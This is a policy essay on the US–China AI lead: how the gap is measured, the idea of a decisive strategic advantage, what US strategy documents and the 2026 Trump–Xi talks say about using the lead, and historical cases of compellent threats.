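# What a state that wins a lead in AI could do with it

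## What an AI lead is and what a leader could do with it

An AI lead is the gap between the best AI systems of one state (the leader) and those of its rival, the strongest state outside the leader's alliance. Analysts usually measure it in months. The United States has led China since at least 2023. Much American writing on AI strategy treats a wider lead as the main goal and focuses less on what the lead is for.

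In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks advocates of racing what the United States would do if it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do) a year or at most two before China. In this scenario, Washington has a year with millions of AGIs while Beijing has none. But Beijing now knows that AGI is possible, can copy or steal a good part of the method, and starts an emergency programme. Branwen considers whether Washington would hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale to cripple them, back a United Nations ban on rival AGIs with carrier air strikes, license the technology to Beijing to buy it off, or do nothing and have a year of economic growth above 10 percent before the Chinese systems arrive.

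Someone who privately favours one of these plans still has to explain why a government would carry it out, when governments tend to choose an easier stopgap. Branwen gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to bomb Moscow while the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. That plan might have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but it was never going to happen. Branwen also does not accept that the AGIs will think of something, because the workable plans open to them may be the same ones their owners have already refused to carry out.

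One reason to seek a lead, even without a plan for using it, is that coming second would be worse. Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that the Manhattan Project was indispensable because an adversary getting the first atomic bomb would have been a catastrophe. This is a good reason to get ahead, but it gives no guidance on what to do afterwards, and it weakens once the rival is clearly behind. Branwen criticizes the Manhattan Project on this last point, because the United States kept building the bomb after it had become clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious project.

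### How large the American lead is

Evaluators measure a lead in months by finding an older model from the leader that does about as well on the same tests as the rival's new model, then counting the time between the two releases. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in 2026 with 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came closest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. When the institute also included DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, the gap ranged from 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. CAISI, the institute's US government counterpart, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about 8 months behind. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, has found an average gap of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to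 14.

The choice of test can matter more than anything else in judging who leads in AI. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding, building web pages and interfaces. Axios covered the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within a week, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the two governments' testers, showed the same model behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20. The hacking tests are more relevant for a state that wants to know what its lead would be worth in a conflict.

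Percentages are harder to interpret, because a gap of a few percent can represent months of progress. Stanford's AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026) reported it, had the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart in April, and an article in the state newspaper China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on an index where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. That gap is about 5 percent of GPT-5's score, but it amounts to four months of progress, roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

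Release dates are also misleading, because laboratories hold models back. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on one index about two months after Opus came out, but Anthropic was already running a stronger model, Mythos, internally when it released Opus. The commenter estimates that this alone widens the gap from two months to about six.

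The most recent estimates lean towards a wider gap. In spring 2026, Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two to three months. In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in *America and China*, written for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) also gave nine months as the upper end. Wang cites no source, but his figure is close to CAISI's measurement and Epoch's long-run average. One plausible cause is better protection against distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. Unnamed insiders cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that American companies have got better at preventing it. The Chinese company Z.ai has missed its date for a new flagship model partly for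 that reason. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if new American rules cut off its access to chips in overseas data centres. Six to nine months looks like the best current figure, but I would not count on it lasting. The China scholar Samm Sacks, interviewed in September for Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), called the gap "narrow and fragile".

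Computing power is a better guide to future systems than model scores, which describe systems that already exist. It also limits how many copies of a finished system a state can run at once, so Branwen's "millions of AGIs" would require a great many data centres. Wang says, again without a source, that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, and expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. China has the advantage in electricity, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States.

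Graylin would rather measure adoption, meaning how widely an economy and its armed forces use AI. By that standard China looks much stronger. It installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, and its chatbot Doubao alone has more than 100 million daily users. American forces can wait over 12 months for permission to use a new model on sensitive work. They reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old, a lag longer than the American lead in models.

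A leader may also misjudge its position. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including some unexpected ones. The food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The more ambitious arguments for racing are about a larger lead than this, called a decisive strategic advantage. A state with this advantage is superior enough to get its way over all others and to keep that position. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state with superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) will have such an advantage.

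The argument is that once AI systems take over AI research, the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress, and the leader's advantage grows. The leader uses its better AI for weapons and industry, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, missile defences, drone swarms and automated factories. It can then shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force, with little loss to itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

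The size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on the speed of that research. Suppose a rival follows the same path of progress as the leader, six months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are always about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If AI research accelerates until capability doubles five times in six months, the leader's systems become 32 times as capable, though the lead is still six months. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". But the rival reaches the same point six months later, so the gap closes again if progress then slows. To keep its advantage, the leader must either go on accelerating or use those months to stop the rival from following, which raises Branwen's question again.

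People who talk about "winning" tend to merge three situations. The first is a lead of some months, which the United States has now. The leader has better products and hacking tools, but its rival can refuse most demands and wait until it has its own. The second is a large lead that will fade, which Branwen describes and which the United States had from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. The leader can do its rival great harm, but only for a while, so it loses bargaining power by waiting. The third is a decisive advantage, which is permanent. Rivals can't catch up or deter the leader, not even with nuclear weapons if the doctrine is right, so the leader doesn't need to bargain.

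Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage", and an Anthropic pitch deck predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later rounds. The American lead is still a matter of months, but those later rounds have barely begun, so the prediction may still come true.

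Many people doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state weapons that defeat everyone else's. Graylin argues that AI development has no finish line and that software and know-how are almost impossible to secure. Drexel thinks runaway self-improvement is unlikely and the race is too close for either side to break away. A close race is weaker evidence against a decisive advantage than it looks, because under the dominance doctrine a lead of a few months would be enough once AI does the research. The main disagreement is over whether AI will speed up research in this way and whether rivals could copy or steal the results. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" accept that AI will speed up research, but they expect humans to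 lose control of superintelligence, in which case no state would have the advantage.

### Four options and the problem of promises

A leader that wants to use its position has four broad options, and each asks the rival to believe something.

- It can force rivals to give up advanced AI. The rival must believe that the leader will carry out its threats if it resists and leave it alone if it gives in.
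- It can offer them a share of the benefits, in which case the rival must believe that the benefits will keep coming after it has given up the means to produce its own.
- It can promise restraint, that is, not to threaten its rivals' survival even if it becomes able to. The rival must trust the present government and every later one that inherits the same power.
- It can try to keep the lead indefinitely, which a rival will tolerate only if it believes that catching up is hopeless or that permanent second place is safe.

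Proposals often combine these. Aschenbrenner would wait until it is clear that the United States will win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and non-interference in its affairs in return for a nonproliferation regime. Under such a regime, states without the dangerous technology would stay without it. The last of Branwen's candidates is to do nothing, which lets the lead run out.

All four run into what political scientists call the commitment problem. States keep their promises to each other partly because the injured party can retaliate or stop keeping its own side of the bargain. The stronger a state becomes, the less it has to fear from either response. Suppose the United States promises to leave China's government alone, and to supply it with the medicines and technology that superintelligence makes possible, if China closes its own programme. While the two countries are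 nearly level, China can respond to a breach by restarting the programme. Ten years later, with the United States far ahead, China may have no effective response, and only America's own wish to keep its word would hold it to the deal.

Even if the officials who make the promise are sincere, China would still have to consider whether their successors would keep it. Branwen asks advocates of racing who the "you" in their plans is and why they are sure that this person will be in charge when the time comes, and a rival government has even more reason to ask these questions.

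Threats have the same weakness, because every threat includes a promise not to carry out the harm if the target complies. A government that expects the leader to harm it either way has no reason to comply.

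## What United States government documents say the lead is for

Since 2021, two administrations and two commissions that Congress set up have written at length about why the United States must be ahead in AI. A Chinese official who wanted to know which of these options Washington has in mind would find very little in their publications about what final situation the United States hopes for, what it offers or demands of other states, what would end the competition, or what limits it accepts on using its lead. No major document names an event or condition that would end the competition in AI, and the clearest description of what Washington wants from Beijing is in a defence strategy that is mostly about other things.

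It also matters whether American officials treat dominance as a goal or as a means. A government that wants a lead to deter an attack on Taiwan can ask how large a lead that requires. If dominance is the goal itself, no lead is enough, and any progress by the rival counts as a loss, whatever the rival intends to do with it.

### From two generations to "as large of a lead as possible"

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. Its members wrote that the United States had to win the AI competition with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and to work more closely with AI companies. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips, a lead of four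 or five years at the industry's usual pace. Officials have not specified the size of the lead in any later strategy.

The commissioners hoped for a world in which democracies set the rules for new technology. They did not say what China's place in that world would be, or how anyone would know that the United States had won. Their proposals for dealing with China were mostly about avoiding accidents. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to ask China and Russia to do the same, and to hold regular high-level talks with China on science and technology. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would respect one.

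Eighteen months later the Biden administration abandoned the idea of a fixed margin. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said that the United States had previously used export controls to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and that this no longer suited the times. In technologies as fundamental as advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

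Sullivan was talking about chips in this line, though people often quote it as if it were about AI. AI was a large part of the reason the chips mattered. He treated the lead as a means to military and economic strength, calling advanced computing a "force multiplier" for both. But he set no upper limit on the lead, so China could not satisfy the policy by behaving well. The administration announced its broad controls on chip exports three weeks later. In April 2023 Sullivan offered partial reassurance, saying that the controls were narrow and were not a "technology blockade", but he did not say when they would end.

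Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, the most careful of the documents, sets three aims: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to build a stable international framework for governing it. The third aim comes closest to describing a final situation, but it covers only rules and institutions, not how much power each state would hold under them. Biden ordered the State Department to write a strategy for promoting AI norms abroad, including guidance on dealing with competitors. A companion framework forbids government agencies from using AI in ways that would remove humans from a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

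Officials were thinking about larger stakes than the memorandum suggests. According to Transformer, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would have a decisive strategic advantage had become popular in Washington policy circles. Axios reporters found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. The memorandum's public text has no plan for what the United States would do if it reached AGI first, though the classified annex may contain one.

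In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to what Schmidt's commission had proposed. Three days later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies these companies need.

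The recommendation specifies exactly how to fund the race to AGI but not what should happen afterward. It treats acquiring AGI as the goal, and includes no offer to China, no demand on China, and no rule for how the technology should be used. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model here, because the United States finished its bomb before it had settled what to do about other countries' bombs.

### Dominance in the Trump documents

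Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global AI dominance". The order presents dominance as a means to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July under the title *Winning the Race*, puts more emphasis on dominance itself. It opens by describing the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI, and only then mentions the benefits, which go to whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem".

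Most of the plan is about speeding up the development and use of AI in the United States. The White House wants to remove regulations, build data centres faster, and get AI into government and the armed forces sooner. Abroad, it wants to sell American AI to allies, keep the best chips from adversaries, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, but the plan makes no proposal to China.

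America's AI Action Plan compares competition in AI to the space race. The space race ended with the Moon landing, and the Soviet Union kept its rockets and its government. If the comparison is serious, an American victory in AI would be fairly harmless to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, gave a similar definition in a remark quoted by Transformer, saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". China could lose that contest and still have its own models and army. But the same plan calls for American forces to adopt AI quickly, and the people in Washington who expect AGI soon mean something much larger by winning. Readers in Beijing can't tell which group will decide how to use the lead.

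The National Security Strategy of late 2025 defines a strategy as a plan that connects ends and means, but for AI it gives only an end, that American technology and standards should "drive the world forward". It also says that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and seeks peaceful relations without imposing democracy on countries with other traditions. Less than five months earlier, the same White House had called for global dominance in AI. The two positions are compatible if dominance in AI means better products and more customers, but they conflict if, as the dominance doctrine holds, a state that dominates AI can dominate everything else.

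The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 comes closest to describing an endgame. In it, the Pentagon says that it wants to prevent China from dominating the United States or its allies, and that this does not require "regime change or some other existential struggle". It says it does not aim to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, and it hopes for a "decent peace" on terms that favour Americans but that China can live with. These are most of the assurances a rival would want. But the peace the strategy describes depends on a balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, maintained by military strength on both sides. The strategy does not address what would happen to that balance if one side had superintelligence, or whether the United States would still want it.

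In the same month, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a separate AI strategy for the Pentagon that aims for "military AI dominance". Under it, the armed forces should have new models within 30 days of their public release, and contracts with AI companies should allow "any lawful use". Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems. The strategy does not connect any of this to the decent peace in the other document.

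### The documents compared

| Document | Final situation | Offers to rivals, demands on them | When the competition ends | Limits on using the lead | Dominance or leadership as goal or means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission, March 2021 | Democracies set the rules for technology | Offers talks; asks for a human-only rule on nuclear use | Silent | Humans alone authorise nuclear use | Means |
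| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | Silent | Denies rivals key technology | Silent | Silent | Means, with no upper limit |
| Security memorandum, October 2024 | A stable framework for governing AI | Orders guidance on dealing with competitors | Silent | Humans stay in nuclear decisions; agencies must follow risk rules | Means |
| Review commission, November 2024 | The United States has AGI | Silent in the AGI proposal | Silent, unless AGI is the finish | Silent | Goal |
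| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American AI is the world standard | Denies adversaries chips; counters Chinese influence | Silent, despite the word "race" | Silent | Mostly a goal |
| National Security Strategy, late 2025 | American technology leads; no state dominates the world | Asks for fair trade; offers not to impose democracy | Silent | Renounces global domination | Goal in technology, rejected in world politics |
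| National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | A "decent peace" that China can accept | Offers not to seek regime change; demands that China not dominate others | Silent on AI | Disclaims dominating or humiliating China | Means |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | An "AI-first" military | Silent | Silent | Existing law | Mostly a goal |

Most of the specific limits in the table concern machines acting without people, such as an AI system launching a nuclear weapon on its own. They would not stop a president from using AI to find and disable China's nuclear weapons, which a Chinese planner has more reason to fear. The broader assurances, against domination and regime change, are in two strategies that the next president can replace, and neither strategy mentions AI alongside them.

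### What the two governments said in September and November 2026

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026, in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump played down any agreement on AI. "I want to leave it exactly where it is", he said on the second day of the Washington visit, adding that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But officials from both sides had already been talking. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held what she called their first AI dialogue. Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts to discuss AI earlier, in Geneva in May 2024.

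Within two days of Trump's remark, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the subject "super intelligence". This is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about systems far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but uses "AI" throughout.

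The US-China incident channel is still largely undefined. The fact sheet does not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models. But as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

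Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the talks in Shenzhen, reports that Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also reports that Trump proposed more cooperation in "super intelligence". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Yet he and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump's positions are consistent if he objects to rules made by many countries but is willing to make a few with Xi.

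Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. Bessent used the narrower version when he repeated the point in the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Xiong's account of the meeting includes Xi's general phrase about human control but nothing about military decisions. After Lima, by contrast, both governments included the nuclear commitment in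 their written accounts.

The 2021 commissioners would have welcomed the dialogue, and Biden's memorandum left room for it. The Action Plan includes no such talks with Beijing, but nothing agreed so far conflicts with it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which is also the plan's position. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. This gives the lead a modest purpose, which would justify staying ahead in cyber defence but would not by itself justify shutting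 down China's programme.

The promise at the summits to keep humans involved in military decisions would reduce the leader's advantage, because much of the military value of better AI is that it can act faster than people. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than Bessent's broad version, and Hegseth's contracts allow any lawful use. If the promise is real, the United States will have to change those rules, and until it does, China has little reason to rely on the promise.

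The United States and China also both say they want a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". In nuclear theory, strategic stability means that neither side can gain by striking first, usually because the other could still retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would end that condition, so the United States could not seek both in this sense. The diplomats probably mean something looser, since Xi uses the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade. But Beijing could cite the phrase if Washington ever seeks such an advantage. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

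### The case for silence

A government can have good reasons not to publish its final aim, so leaving it out is not necessarily careless. A public aim is hard to change. In January 1943 Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. By the summer of 1945 some of Harry Truman's advisers thought Japan might surrender sooner if it could keep its emperor. But offering that would have looked like a retreat from a famous promise, and the Allies' final public demand left the assurance out. A president who announced today that China must give up frontier AI would have the same difficulty accepting anything less.

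Nobody knows yet how useful the lead will be. The 2021 commissioners wrote more than a year before ChatGPT, so a detailed plan for using the lead would have been about the wrong technology. Trump's officials have disagreed about the basic facts. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. People who expect superintelligence and people who want to sell chips can both support "winning", but they would have to argue over an explicit plan for using the lead.

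The risk of alarming China is a better reason for silence than any of these. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and mainly want AI to strengthen industry and services. Transformer makes a similar case from Chinese documents. The government's AI+ plan does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. An American document on how to use superintelligence against China could persuade Beijing to start the race that Washington fears losing.

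American officials have published the alarming message that they are in a race for dominance. They have not said what the United States would do after winning, though that might calm a rival. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025, and one Chinese participant there said that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is what one would expect. Officials who read that their rival is racing for global dominance, and find nothing about what it would do afterwards, have to plan for the worst.

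Washington has not told Beijing what conduct would keep it safe from American superiority in AI. Defenders of Washington's silence about how it would use the lead sometimes compare it to American policy on Taiwan, where Washington has long avoided saying whether it would fight. But Washington also assures Beijing that it does not support Taiwanese independence, and by the Chinese account Trump repeated this in Shenzhen. Beijing therefore has some idea of how to avoid a war, even though it doesn't know exactly what the United States would do in one. Washington could give a similar assurance on AI without publishing an endgame, by ruling out certain uses of the lead and leaving the rest open.

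## Forcing rivals to give up advanced AI

Beijing would most like Washington to rule out using an American lead to threaten China with harm unless it closes its advanced AI programme. Few advocates of racing state the threat so bluntly. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, that the United States must "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which offered states help with peaceful nuclear technology and ultimately rested on American military power. The same power would back the deal he would offer China.

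Political scientists call this compellence, the use of threats to make a state give something up or change course. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from deterrence, which uses threats to keep a state from doing something. A deterrent threat can stand for decades while nothing happens, but a compellent threat works only if the target acts. Compellence therefore needs a demand clear enough that both sides know what would satisfy it, a threat the target believes, and an assurance that the pressure will stop if the target complies.

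A demand that a rival give up advanced AI is hard even to write. China could close its largest data centres or hand over its best chips, and inspectors could check that it had, but nobody can recall the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already released. The leader would also have to specify which AI China may keep, and revise those terms as chips improved. A rival that expects the terms to keep changing can't be sure that anything it does will be enough.

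The usual ways to force a rival to give up advanced AI are denying it chips, sabotaging its work and threatening military action. Denial and sabotage can work without any threat, by leaving the rival with less computing power or a failed training run. American chip controls already limit China in this way, but they give it no reason to change course because the United States has not said what would end them. Sabotage is awkward to threaten, because a state that describes how it would break into a laboratory shows the laboratory what to fix. Military action, such as air strikes on data centres, is easier to threaten but would be far more dangerous to carry out.

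Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, and *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects their reasons. The challenger has to make the first move, so its threat is less believable. Giving in is humiliating, and people resist losing what they have more than they strive for gains. The political scientist Barry Posen adds that a state that gives in to a compellent threat invites the next one. Posen's reason matters especially for AI, because the rival would be giving up the systems it would need to resist another demand.

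A made-up example shows how much an assurance against further demands can matter. Suppose a rival would lose 10 units by closing its AI programme, and sees a 50 percent chance of further demands that would lose it another 40. Its expected loss from complying is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. The leader threatens harm worth 50 if the rival refuses, but the rival sees only a 40 percent chance that the leader means it. Its expected loss from refusing is therefore 0.4 × 50 = 20, so it refuses. To change that through the threat alone, the leader would have to raise the rival's belief in it above 60 percent. If the leader instead offers an assurance that cuts the chance of further demands to 10 percent, the expected loss from complying falls to 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14, and the rival complies with no change in the threat.

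More power doesn't necessarily help the leader make a rival comply. Suppose the leader pulls further ahead, and the rival now thinks it 80 percent likely that the leader will carry out its threat. The rival's expected loss from refusing is then 40. But if the larger lead also makes the rival 90 percent sure of further demands, its expected loss from complying is 46, so it still refuses.

### How often such threats have worked

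To test such ideas, Sechser built a dataset of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force if it did not comply. He left out threats between states already at war and cases in which the challenger had already seized what it wanted. He kept probable bluffs, because a target can't know at the time that a threat is a bluff.

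*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) used such episodes to examine whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others, and found that nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, nuclear states got their way without using force 20 percent of the time, and other states 32 percent. Nuclear states had no statistical advantage even when the target had no nuclear weapons. They had only ten successes, which implies about 50 attempts, so six more successes would have closed the gap.

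Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the result to the nature of nuclear weapons, which are poor tools for conquering territory and bring great outrage and risk on a state that uses them as punishment. This makes their finding less discouraging for an AI leader. Hacking tools that could shut down a rival's data centres, or drones that could seize them, might be precise enough to do what nuclear weapons can't, with less outrage and risk.

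Counting successes also ignores how much each state demanded. A contributor to the academic blog Duck of Minerva illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and targets give in to half of the demands from each group. Both groups have the same success rate, but the strong states get three times as much. Matthew Kroenig argued in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* that nuclear superiority does help in a crisis. An overview from the think tank CNAS (2014) names his paper and Sechser and Fuhrmann's as two of the most widely discussed statistical studies in the field.

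Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear compellence succeeds 30 percent of the time and offer a way to reconcile the two sides. When a state can see a crisis coming, it can back away early if it is too weak or cares too little. The states that stay in are well matched, so their relative power no longer predicts who will win. When a demand takes the target by surprise, the target has had no chance to back away, so a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger. By this reasoning, an ultimatum would be more likely to work after a secret breakthrough in AI than after years of open racing, in which China would have had time to decide how much it was willing to risk.

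### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

While only the United States had atomic bombs, it extracted very little from Moscow. James Byrnes, Harry Truman's secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about it and conceded nothing. Over the next few years Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade only in May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for most of a year.

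Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in the spring of 1946. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. He also never told Stalin to stop work on a Soviet bomb or face war. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore good evidence that superiority alone does not make a rival obey, but weaker evidence about what an explicit threat would have achieved.

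Several prominent people wanted to make that threat, or to attack without making it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became dangerous. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should demand a Soviet withdrawal from Berlin and eastern Germany, and raze Soviet cities if Stalin refused.

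Truman's government rejected preventive war partly because it would not have worked. In mid-1947 the United States had about a dozen bombs, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. There were also political and moral reasons. Sam Winter-Levy, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a first strike, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

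They also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably test a bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one the next month. American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the air, yet some senior officials refused at first to believe that the monopoly had ended, according to an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A rival's first superintelligence would leave no such trace, so a leader might deliver its ultimatum after it had lost its advantage.

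### Libya and Iran

In December 2003, after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. President George W. Bush said that Libya could now "regain a secure and respected place among the nations". The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In March 2011, after Gaddafi turned his army on an uprising, NATO began bombing his forces. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

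Bush's officials almost certainly had no such plan. Libya was also years away from a bomb in 2003, with many of its centrifuge parts still in boxes, so Gaddafi might not have had one by 2011 even if he had refused. But this would do little to reassure a government in his position, because the people who gave the assurance had left office, an unforeseen crisis changed what their successors wanted, and Libya had nothing left to deter them.

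Iran's experience with its nuclear programme is relevant to both assurances and the use of force. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. In the spring of 2025 he demanded a new deal within about two months and threatened military action. Iran refused to give up uranium enrichment. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next round of talks, and American bombers hit three nuclear sites on June 22.

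Iran refused even though the threat was highly credible. Based on the arithmetic above, one reason may be that after 2018 Iranian leaders had grounds to expect any new concession to lead to further demands. The bombing then achieved part of what the threat had not. It wrecked enrichment plants that had taken decades to build, but international inspectors could no longer say where Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, was. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026. A Council on Foreign Relations article had already suggested that the June strikes might begin a series of nuclear crises rather than end one.

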